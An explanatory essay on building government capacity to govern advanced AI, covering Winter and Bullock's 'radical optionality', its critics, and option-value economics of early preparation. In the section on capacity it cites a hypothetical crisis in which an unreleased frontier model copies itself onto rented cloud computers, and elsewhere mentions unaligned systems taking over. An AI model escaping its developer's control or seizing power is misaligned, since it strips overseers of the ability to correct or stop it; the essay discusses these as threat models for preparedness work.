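# Building the capacity to govern advanced AI before it is needed: the case for it and the objections

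## What governance capacity is, and why the timing is disputed

Governance capacity is the staff, knowledge, tools, information channels and legal authority that let a government or an international body act competently in a field. It has existed for decades in civil aviation and banking, but most states have only begun to build it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about how much to build now, before anyone knows whether, when or how a government will have to restrain a dangerous system.

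The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, drafting letters and analysing data. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) also discusses the possibility of transformative AI, which would bring a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The gravest worry about such systems is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nobody can say with confidence how likely either is, and the dispute about timing starts from that uncertainty.

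### The parts of a capacity

Some definitions of governance capacity are broader than others. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, a study of how to set up AI institutions, uses the term to mean "the infrastructural and human make-up of the institution", or its equipment and people. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, adds legal authority and the ability to build political support. The broader definition is more useful for AI, because a government can have excellent equipment and people and still be unable to act on what they find.

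The most obvious part of governance capacity is an institution responsible for the work. Britain has the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading AI systems before their public release. Such an institution uses tools like optstop, open-source software published by the AI Security Institute that keeps testing a language model where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise. Tools for verification, the technical and institutional means of checking that a party keeps an agreement or rule, are at an earlier stage, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* calls the field nascent.

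Expertise is harder to buy, because governments struggle to recruit technical people in any field, and in AI they bid against some of the richest companies in the world. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts whether the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Union, has the specialists to judge AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The paper compares the office with METR, a private evaluation organisation whose 30 employees work on little besides the risks from agents.

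The experts need a way to get information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes frontier developers publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock contrast it with the European Union's Code of Practice, which asks developers for much more detail, some of it given privately to the regulator.

Legal authority is the power to demand or forbid something. The European AI Office has it, but few of its counterparts do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws and guidance of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. It lists 31 AI-specific bodies, of which four have enforcement powers, and one of those four, in Kenya, exists only in a bill.

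*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) includes a hypothetical case that shows how the parts of governance capacity depend on one another. An unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Detecting this takes information and tools. Some agency has to be responsible for responding, people who understand the model have to advise it, and a law has to let it compel the cloud provider to switch the machines off. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a government with only some of these "may effectively hold nothing". In their pilot study, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government functions they had rated, with no realistic substitute for any of the 12. The research team did the ratings itself and treats them as tentative, but the argument that the parts depend on one another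 does not rely on them.

It also makes capacity hard to judge from outside. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its lowest grade to national policies that name no oversight body and its highest to those that guarantee ring-fenced, long-term funding and include plans to recruit, train and keep specialists. A policy could score well before a ministry had hired anyone.

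### Building, legislating and using

Debates about AI policy often treat three decisions as one: to build a capacity, to write binding rules, and to use the capacity or the rules. Building capacity means hiring people, writing test software and setting up ways to communicate with AI companies. Writing binding rules means placing legal duties on someone, usually the developer. A legislature can also write a rule that takes effect only when a trigger, a condition set in advance, is met. Using the capacity or the rules means acting on a developer or a model, for instance by refusing to allow a release or ordering a shutdown. It also includes pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, especially of AI research done by AI.

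Someone who thinks a moratorium on AI would be a disaster may not object to a government testing laboratory. The argument is heated in large part because people treat the laboratory as a first step toward a moratorium. That fear is understandable, but it is a prediction about politics and needs its own evidence.

A government can build capacity without doing the other two, as Britain has. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, found in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute had world-class technical capacity but still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In a count of British law that closed the same month, Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding provisions that bear on general-purpose AI. All are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime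 and policing, and none places a duty on the company that provides the model. The AI Security Institute runs tests all the time, so in a loose sense it uses its tools, but it cannot order a developer to hold a model back.

The government began to seek such powers only later. In October 2026 it tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Smith (2026) reported this with some alarm in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of a power to stop.

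The British pattern is common. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have at least one provision on evaluating AI, but only six such provisions across the whole sample are in binding law. The reverse also happens, when a law depends on public competence that it does not create. Mengesha and colleagues point out that laws requiring companies to report serious incidents, such as SB 53, presume a public office that can trace, contain and repair what the companies report.

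### Why law arrives late

Technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt, which scholars of technology regulation call the pacing problem (unrelated to pacing in the sense above). Winter and Bullock give the example of the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which dealt with home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The lag is already visible in AI. Schwab and colleagues note that much of the material they mapped dates from 2023 to 2026, and that governments wrote it with models in mind that were several steps less capable than those now in use. Brazil's general AI bill has spent more than three years in committee. AI is also difficult to govern because a model may have abilities that its makers do not know about when they release it.

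Governments also face a deeper problem than speed, now called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could redirect it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, researchers worked out only in the 1950s how car exhaust produced the smog over Los Angeles, and by then drivers, manufacturers and the city's layout all stood in the way of a quick remedy.

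Collingridge did not intend his dilemma as a counsel of despair, though readers often take it that way. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip his remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open, which preserves what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to choose once more is known. He also advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure because they are so hard to reverse. Both sides of the AI dispute can cite him in support. Early capacity keeps choices open, as its advocates want, but a large new agency with its own budget and doctrine can become as hard to redirect as the projects he distrusted.

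The historical record is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial countries have managed many hazards rather well. Some technologies were new but caused harm in familiar ways, as with most air pollution. In other cases, such as civil aviation, operators built wide safety margins into equipment and routines because everyone dreaded an accident. The article places AI among the harder cases, technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that both knowledge and control are weak. It also qualifies the successes, since letting regulation lag behind harm works only if nature can withstand the damage without collapsing before regulation catches up.

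Los Angeles could suffer smog, study it and then clean its air because the city survived. After an existential catastrophe, no one would be left to apply the lessons, so governments could not fix the mistake later, even at great expense. There is also little to learn from having survived so far. The article discusses gene-splicing and particle-collider experiments that some experts thought might end in catastrophe. The experiments went ahead without disaster, which the article says could be due to good judgement or luck. Governments had firm control over that work because they funded it, and the researchers were few and knew one another. Governments have less control over frontier AI because private companies fund most of it.

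Fraud and computer intrusions carried out with AI are recoverable harms that ordinary trial and error can deal with. Winter and Bullock accept in principle that a small chance of infinite loss can outweigh a large finite benefit, but they deny that governments should therefore restrict AI. They argue that development would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They propose what they call radical optionality, which means avoiding heavy regulation now while spending heavily on the capacity to regulate later.

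### How much time there is

The dispute over timing is about how lead time compares with warning time. Lead time is the time between deciding to build a capacity and having it work. Warning time is the time between a clear sign that a government will need the capacity and the moment it does. If warning time is longer than lead time, a government can wait for the sign and lose little. Otherwise, a government that waits will be late, however well it then performs. Stix adds that governments caught by surprise tend to use existing institutions because that is quicker than creating new ones.

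There is little evidence on how long it takes to build the capacity to govern AI. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers, but they list this among their assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues judged that a competent government could improvise only one of their 13 rated functions in the time a crisis would allow. However, no function had more than two ratings, and another 52 on their list had none.

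Forecasters disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). In July 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reported median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The institute sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates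 also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely.

These forecasts differ partly because they define the event differently. Even so, two to twenty-four years is a wide range to plan an agency around. A late median is also less reassuring than it looks. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the experts' figures imply a very roughly 40 per cent chance by then.

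There are three main objections to building early. The first is lock-in, where an early design persists because changing it has become costly or politically hard. Institutions designed with too little knowledge may entrench the wrong approach. The second is waste. Governments may use money and scarce talent to prepare for a danger that never comes, unless they confine themselves to low-regret measures, which cost little or bring other benefits if the danger doesn't arrive. The third is misuse of power. A government that gains the ability to inspect or halt AI development may use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

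## The argument as its proponents state it

People worried about catastrophic risks were arguing for early preparation a decade before governments had frontier models to test. They were answering the sensible objection that nobody can usefully prepare for a technology that does not exist yet.

### The five-year warning

Robert Wiblin addressed that objection in *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, a 2015 essay for 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on doing good through one's career. He accepted much of the objection. As a technology approaches, people learn what form it will take, what would make it safer and whom they need to persuade, so an hour of work probably becomes more valuable nearer the critical moment. For example, people could directly influence nuclear weapons policy in the 1940s but not in the 1920s.

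Wiblin replied that the person in the 1920s could still have built capacity. He listed investments that he thought take decades, including training specialists in security policy, gaining the credibility and contacts to change a policy quickly, strengthening controls on the spread of weapons, and improving forecasting inside governments and militaries. He then imagined a memo arriving in 2050 with a warning that someone will invent smarter-than-human AI within five years. Five years would be too short to make these investments, so the memo's readers would have to rely on whatever their predecessors had built. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), for the view that capacity building is among the best ways to lower catastrophic risk.

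Wiblin asserted these lead times without demonstrating them, and they probably vary widely, since a government can hire a team faster than it can mend its relations with a rival. Wiblin also assumed that decades were available, telling readers who were then 30 to prepare for problems 20 or 30 years away. If Jack Clark's forecast for 2028 is even roughly right, a twenty-year effort that begins in 2026 will produce results too late. Short timelines strengthen the case for immediately starting work that takes two or three years, but they weaken the case for the slowest items on Wiblin's list.

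### Why later AI cannot do all the preparing

A newer reason for waiting, which appeals to people who expect very capable AI, is that the AI will do the preparatory work better than humans can. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine this reason at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They say an intelligence explosion begins when AI can stand in for human researchers and so speeds up research, including research on AI. They estimate that total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If that continues after AI matches human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in under ten years.

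Governments would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

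Proponents are answering a sceptic who argues that alignment is the only thing worth working on now. On this view, if the first superintelligent systems are not aligned, meaning that they do not pursue the goals their makers intend, they will take over and no other preparation will matter. If they are aligned, people can ask them to solve every other problem.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to later AI. They see little point in people searching for new drugs themselves if AI will soon do it far faster. But they argue that some challenges arrive before the AI that could deal with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and the wiser AI developed later would then belong to that group.

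Other opportunities close early because precedents last. States are setting norms on autonomous weapons now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

A separate difficulty is that treaties and institutions take years to negotiate. Superintelligent advice would not necessarily shorten that much, because humans still have to meet, learn and agree. Officials who will have to make decisions during an intelligence explosion need to learn beforehand. Even using AI advice takes preparation, because civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States cannot easily use the most powerful models, and changing the procurement and privacy rules takes time.

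Their last reason concerns what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing their own future position. The United States and China could agree today that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a state values a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of getting them all. The expected share is the same, but most people value the first fifth of an enormous fortune more than the last. If, purely for illustration, value rises with the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) and the gamble is worth 0.2. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign, because sharing would leave it with 0.45 and keeping everything is worth 1.

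The early challenges and the time lags are reasons to build governance capacity. The arguments from precedent and from the veil of ignorance go further and support making binding commitments now. Such commitments risk lock-in, and a space treaty that lasts 60 years is as much an example of that as of foresight. To reduce this risk, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that some early rules be temporary or take effect only after a trigger. For instance, limits on claiming resources in space might apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun. They suggest agreeing in advance on what counts as its start, such as the point when half of machine learning researchers' labour has been automated.

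### The four premises of radical optionality

Winter and Bullock published the fullest statement of the argument in April 2026 through the Institute for Law & AI, where Winter is director and Bullock a senior research fellow. They are more cautious about early commitments, and they rest their case on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
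2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best secure the benefits and limit the risks.
3. A technology with such large effects and with military as well as civilian uses will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

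The argument for hurrying depends on the assumption that there is a real chance of transformative AI within ten years. Winter and Bullock do not defend this assumption, and they accept that their measures would become mostly redundant if progress in AI stalled. The assumption is modest, though, because even an expert whose median date for transformative AI is 2050 can consistently hold it.

The argument assumes that governments are uncertain what AI systems will do and which rule would suit them, since a government that knew both should write the rule. It also assumes that this uncertainty will shrink while there is still time to act, though Winter and Bullock do not list that assumption. If the decisive evidence arrives only with the disaster, keeping options open gains little, although trained staff would still respond better than untrained ones.

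If private companies and ordinary courts could handle transformative AI without new oversight, governments would be building capacity they never needed. Winter and Bullock defend the need for oversight by comparing transformative AI to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy. They expect transformative AI to have military uses that may be comparable. The comparison shows that some oversight is likely, but it gives little guidance on how much, because general-purpose models, unlike nuclear weapons, have thousands of ordinary civilian uses.

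The assumption is easier to accept as a prediction about politics. A reader who thinks oversight is a mistake may still expect frightened voters to demand it, and may prefer that the officials responsible understand the technology. Bullock (2026) makes this case to AI companies in the newsletter AI Frontiers. The argument depends on informed officials regulating more narrowly than uninformed ones, which is plausible, but informed officials may also find more to regulate.

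Without the fourth assumption, for which the evidence is thin, a government could simply wait for a clear sign.

The four assumptions together support building capacity, but they do not show that governments should hold back from binding rules in the meantime, which is the other half of radical optionality. For that half, Winter and Bullock also argue that rules for poorly understood risks often turn out useless or harmful and are hard to change afterwards, and they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. An early preview of the essay listed the assumption that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. The published version omits it, which makes the list easier for pessimists to accept, but the preference for light regulation still depends on something close to it.

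"Radical" refers to how much governments should be willing to spend. Clark's newsletter review, *Import AI 456* (2026), quotes the published text as calling for "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital". An earlier copy had "almost unlimited". Winter and Bullock would accept even a 95 per cent chance that the spending is wasted.

### The measures and the choices they protect

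Winter and Bullock recommend eight kinds of measure. The first is to make companies disclose information, so that a government can write well-informed rules later. Transparency requirements make a company publish information, while reporting requirements make it tell an agency in confidence, so reports can include details too sensitive to publish. The United States nearly adopted reporting requirements under President Biden, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protect their models from theft. AI companies asked for changes but did not oppose the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to using a defence production law as the legal basis, and the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock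 would follow disclosure with audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company keeps to it.

Whistleblower protection helps a government learn of dangers that a company does not report. California's SB 53 mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection nationwide and cover reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken. Winter and Bullock illustrate such a danger with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company that released a similar model to the public without warning would probably not have broken any law.

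Evaluations let a government check a developer's claims for itself and recognise when a trigger has occurred. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, a firm legal basis and more money. They would also subsidise independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Because test results are of limited use if they stay in one office, Winter and Bullock also recommend secure channels between agencies and between allies, so that a joint response remains possible. Britain and the United States already share some results and sometimes test models together.

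Winter and Bullock want governments to employ more specialists than their current duties require, so that they have the option of acting quickly. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the American government could call on in an emergency. The British institute receives roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, but Winter and Bullock consider even the British figure far below what a rational government would spend.

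Securing model weights protects the option of delaying a release. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If a foreign government has stolen the weights, a delay withholds the model from others but not from that government. Winter and Bullock recommend setting detailed voluntary security standards and making compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts.

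Flexible rules and definitions let a regulator adjust a law's reach without returning to the legislature. A fixed definition can quickly become outdated, as the cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have within months. The European Union's AI Act lets officials update many details, but its text applies certain duties to models rather than companies, and it is now often unclear when a modified model counts as new. Winter and Bullock also favour rules that take effect only after a trigger. They admit that flexibility reduces democratic control, because agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do.

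Their last recommendation is to avoid broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A budget bill in June 2025 contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress can always override state laws later, but it passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban or follow it with federal rules. Leaving the states free therefore preserves both their rules and the chance to learn from them. However, a Congress that rarely legislates may also fail to override state laws that prove harmful. Winter and Bullock answer that Congress usually attaches preemption to a federal law on the same subject, and could do so here.

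### The rival views

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing law and help industry agree on voluntary standards. In Winter and Bullock's account, history supports this view. The American government largely left the early internet alone, with good results. Heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing the smoke of other fuels. Winter and Bullock reply that such optimists usually doubt, without saying so, that AI will become very powerful. That may be true of many libertarians, but it does not answer one who expects AI to become powerful and governments to handle it badly. Their better answer to that person is that governments will intervene anyway.

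Supporters of private governance want private bodies to do most of the supervision. Dean Ball, who according to Persuasion was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has proposed one such system, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark another. In both, a government office certifies private regulators, which compete to supervise AI companies. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball distinguishes "really good LLMs" (large language models) from "the future systems", which he thinks call for a radically different approach to policy.

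Winter and Bullock point out that both schemes depend on a highly competent public office to judge whether a private regulator deserves its licence. They add that an industry body cannot force a company to follow its standards. Bullock calls private governance compatible with radical optionality, and Clark, who co-wrote one of the two proposals, agrees with all of the essay's recommendations. The remaining disagreement is about what the office must be able to do. Supervising private testers takes fewer staff than testing models directly, but a government that relies entirely on private testers may struggle to tell when they are wrong.

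Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a deeper challenge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, though they do not address Winter and Bullock's essay. They argue against extraordinary interventions, meaning measures that act on harms not yet demonstrated, restrict people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypass normal lawmaking. They hold that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

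Their main example is an attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands. Nuclear non-proliferation has been enormously expensive, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The methods are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to contain these capabilities would have to license releases and restrict open models, then tighten its controls as the technology spread.

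Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The internet brought new kinds of attack, and defenders responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have benefited from them even though attackers could download them too. For biological attacks, they recommend measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They concede that the early years of internet security were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended.

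The challenge limits the value of some of the options in radical optionality. If anyone can download a comparable model a few months later, the power to delay a release gains only those months. They may still be valuable, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Their argument concerns people who misuse AI, and it offers less help against a model that acts on its own. Resilience also needs governance capacity, including early warning systems, agencies that work together and money for local defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not good at these things, which is part of why drastic action by the president looks tempting.

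People on the other side want strict rules at once, such as a treaty against frontier AI development or a licensing system that admits only systems already proven safe. Winter and Bullock object that requiring proof of safety in advance would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future and ignores the harm regulation itself can do. They also doubt that governments can predict a technology well enough to regulate it in advance. In the podcast conversation *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also discussed the danger, in the European approach, that a government may adopt rules without the expertise to enforce them.

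Winter and Bullock's final argument to these critics is that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so its supporters should back achievable measures while they campaign for more. Much of this is persuasive, since any enforceable ban would need inspectors, tests and information from companies. But a critic who expects disaster within a few years has reason to hesitate, because political attention is limited and a government with an admired testing institute may find it easier to put off the law that would give the institute power to stop anything. Bullock accepts that his strategy does not go far enough for people confident in strict regulation, but he thinks they should still prefer it to the present situation.

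### How cheap and how neutral the measures are

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation and that taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. The closest they come to a figure is for the abandoned American reporting rule, which they say would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. This estimate leaves out the testing and record-keeping behind each report, although the leading companies already do much of that work. The companies' mild reaction to the rule is better evidence that the burden was small.

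Other measures have larger drawbacks, as Winter and Bullock partly acknowledge. Audits are more burdensome than reports, published disclosures can expose trade secrets, and whistleblower laws can invite frivolous lawsuits. Security standards are voluntary in name, but a company that needs federal contracts would have to meet them, and strict security tends to slow research because fewer people can share code and data. State laws are the hardest to judge. Winter and Bullock call the fear of a burdensome patchwork "almost purely hypothetical", but they advise waiting until the burden is visible, and by then companies will have borne some of it. The claim that the drawbacks are negligible is convincing for hiring and government research. For audits, security and state laws, it depends on legislatures passing well-designed versions, which Winter and Bullock say will not necessarily be easy.

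The essay's preview ended with the claim that optimists and pessimists "should agree on building" the capacity, whatever they later do with it. They agree on some policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's AI Action Plan have all supported more evaluation, and both the Biden and Trump administrations called for hiring more AI specialists. Kapoor and Narayanan report that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who do not both favour transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

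That agreement has produced little federal law. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on the shared proposals, and Winter and Bullock describe the bills for a federal evaluation system as messaging exercises with no serious chance of passing. Part of the explanation may be that politicians can support a measure in general without giving anything up, but to fund it they must take money from something else. There is also some real disagreement. Despite his support, Clark doubts that the new powers would be as hard to abuse as Winter and Bullock think, and Bullock concedes that a libertarian may see the same danger.

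A reader of Bullock's article pointed to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 that lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader argued that an agency under that kind of political control will struggle to build an expert staff. If so, money and early action may not be enough to create the capacity to govern AI in the United States, even where everyone agrees that it is needed. This difficulty arises whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

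## Whether preparation is worth its cost when the danger may never come

Winter and Bullock argue from expected value that governments should spend heavily on preparation even if the money will probably be wasted, because a large enough benefit can justify a cost that usually brings nothing. Economists have studied irreversible decisions under uncertainty since the 1970s, and their best-known result seems to favour waiting.

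### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the result in 1974 for the use of land. Suppose an authority can dam a valley now or wait ten years, during which it will learn how much people value the wild valley. It can still build the dam if it waits, but it cannot bring the valley back once it has built the dam. Arrow and Fisher showed that building now then has to pass a stricter test than expected benefits above expected costs, because it also gives up the option value of waiting, which is the value of being able to act on what the authority will learn.

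Claude Henry reached the same conclusion separately in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner does not mind risk.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business. In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building today brings an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen brings an expected profit of $773 in today's money. The firm gives up a year of sales but avoids owning a factory whose widgets sell for $100.

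A new AI agency resembles the factory in some ways. A government that waits to build one can spend the money on something else, or choose a better design later. But if the agency takes four years to build, a government that waits until the danger appears will be too late to respond competently. Advocates of waiting and advocates of preparing can therefore both claim option value for their policy. Choosing between them requires estimating how large and how likely the losses are from committing too early and from starting too late.

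The factory example also assumes that the firm learns next year's price whatever it does. In AI, much of the useful information comes from people who test models and question developers. A government that waits for better information but employs nobody to produce or understand it will learn less than it hoped. This favours first building the parts of governance capacity that produce information.

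### A worked example

The answer depends on whether a warning would come early enough to build the capacity in time, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the capacity takes four years to build, that the warning comes one year before the danger, and that the danger arrives at a steady rate of 10 per cent a year. A government that starts now will be ready in time if the danger does not arrive within four years, which has a probability of e^(−0.1 × 4), or about 67 per cent. A government that waits for the warning will finish three years after the danger has arrived. If the warning came five years ahead, the second government would finish with a year to spare and would have lost nothing by waiting.

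Now add values, in units that stand for no real currency. Being ready with the right design is worth 1,000. Building costs 20. A wrong design brings no benefit and does another 100 of damage, perhaps by burdening harmless companies. A capacity that arrives late is worth nothing. If *w* is the chance that the design is wrong, the expected gain from building now is

670 × (1 − *w*) − 20 − 100 × *w*

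The gain stays positive until *w* reaches 650/770, or about 84 per cent. On these numbers a government should build early even if it thinks its design is probably wrong. Two changes make the case much weaker.

| Assumptions | Building early pays until the chance of a wrong design reaches |
|---|---|
| The danger is real and a wrong design costs 100 | about 84% |
| The danger is real and a wrong design costs 1,000 | about 39% |
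| The danger has a 5% chance of being real and a wrong design costs 100 | about 10% |

In the first two cases, the harm a bad design does matters far more than the cost of building. Some evidence from other fields suggests that legal mistakes can be harmful. Gans (2024), an economist's paper on how fast society should adopt AI, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

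The third case is close to the one Winter and Bullock have in mind, with a 95 per cent chance that the money achieves nothing. If the design is certain to be right, the expected benefit is 33.5 and the cost is 20, so the spending is justified, though by less than two to one. Winter and Bullock say that it would be justified "a thousand times over", which requires a benefit 20,000 times the outlay, or $2 trillion for a $100 million programme. That is not absurd for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but they speak of a 5 per cent chance of "some positive impact", and an agency that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome produces only a fraction of that outcome's value.

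The other problem is that Winter and Bullock count failure only as a loss of money. In the third case, a 10 per cent chance of a harmful design is enough to cancel the whole gain. They partly recognise this, since they tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures and to ignore only the financial cost. Their claim therefore works for staff and laboratories that may prove unnecessary, but it is much weaker for legal powers that can do damage even when they aren't needed.

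The example is also too favourable to early building because it treats late capacity as worthless, although trained people who arrive three years into a crisis may still help. Suppose that late capacity is worth 320 and that a government that waits for the warning always picks the right design. Waiting then yields 300 after the cost of building, and the break-even point in the first case falls from 84 per cent to about 52 per cent.

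The comparison also favours starting today because it assumes that the only alternative is to wait for the warning. A government could instead study the problem for one year and then build. The delay lowers its chance of being ready in time from 67 to 61 per cent. But if it begins with a 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong design, and the year of study brings that below about 24 per cent, the delay improves its overall chance of having the right design ready in time. A short pause to learn can therefore be sensible even when waiting for a clear warning is not, though governments are bad at keeping such pauses to a year.

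### Which work should come first

The example treats capacity as a single thing that a government buys all at once, but some work keeps its value better than other work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord (2014) looked at what happens to different kinds of work done decades ahead.

Research on a specific danger loses the most value when done early, because distant threats are hard to see clearly, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

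Four effects favour early work. Changing direction is worth more the sooner it happens. Training, influence and better organisation help for longer if people acquire them early. An hour spent on growth, such as recruiting, may bring a hundred hours of work later. Some tasks have to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so the first has to begin well before the deadline. Ord was least sure of this last effect, since the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. He thought early work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

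Both figures are guesses, as Ord makes clear, and the distinction behind them is more useful. He argues that nearsightedness is less of a problem for general-purpose resources, such as money, influence and committed people, because they can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter. Much of governance capacity is general-purpose too. A government can use a good recruitment scheme or a secure channel to AI companies for many dangers, whereas a detailed test for one feature of today's models may soon be useless.

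When Ord wrote, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, which left more than 25 years to prepare. If a forecast like Metaculus's October 2032 is right, the danger is closer and easier to see, so starting specific work now has less of a downside, but slow methods such as building a movement have less time to produce results. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down and that this uncertainty should affect the whole range of work people do together.

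Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted most of Ord's scheme but added a reason to do more specific work early. Only people working now can prepare for a danger that comes in five years, whereas many people who start later will also have the chance to prepare for one that comes in 50.

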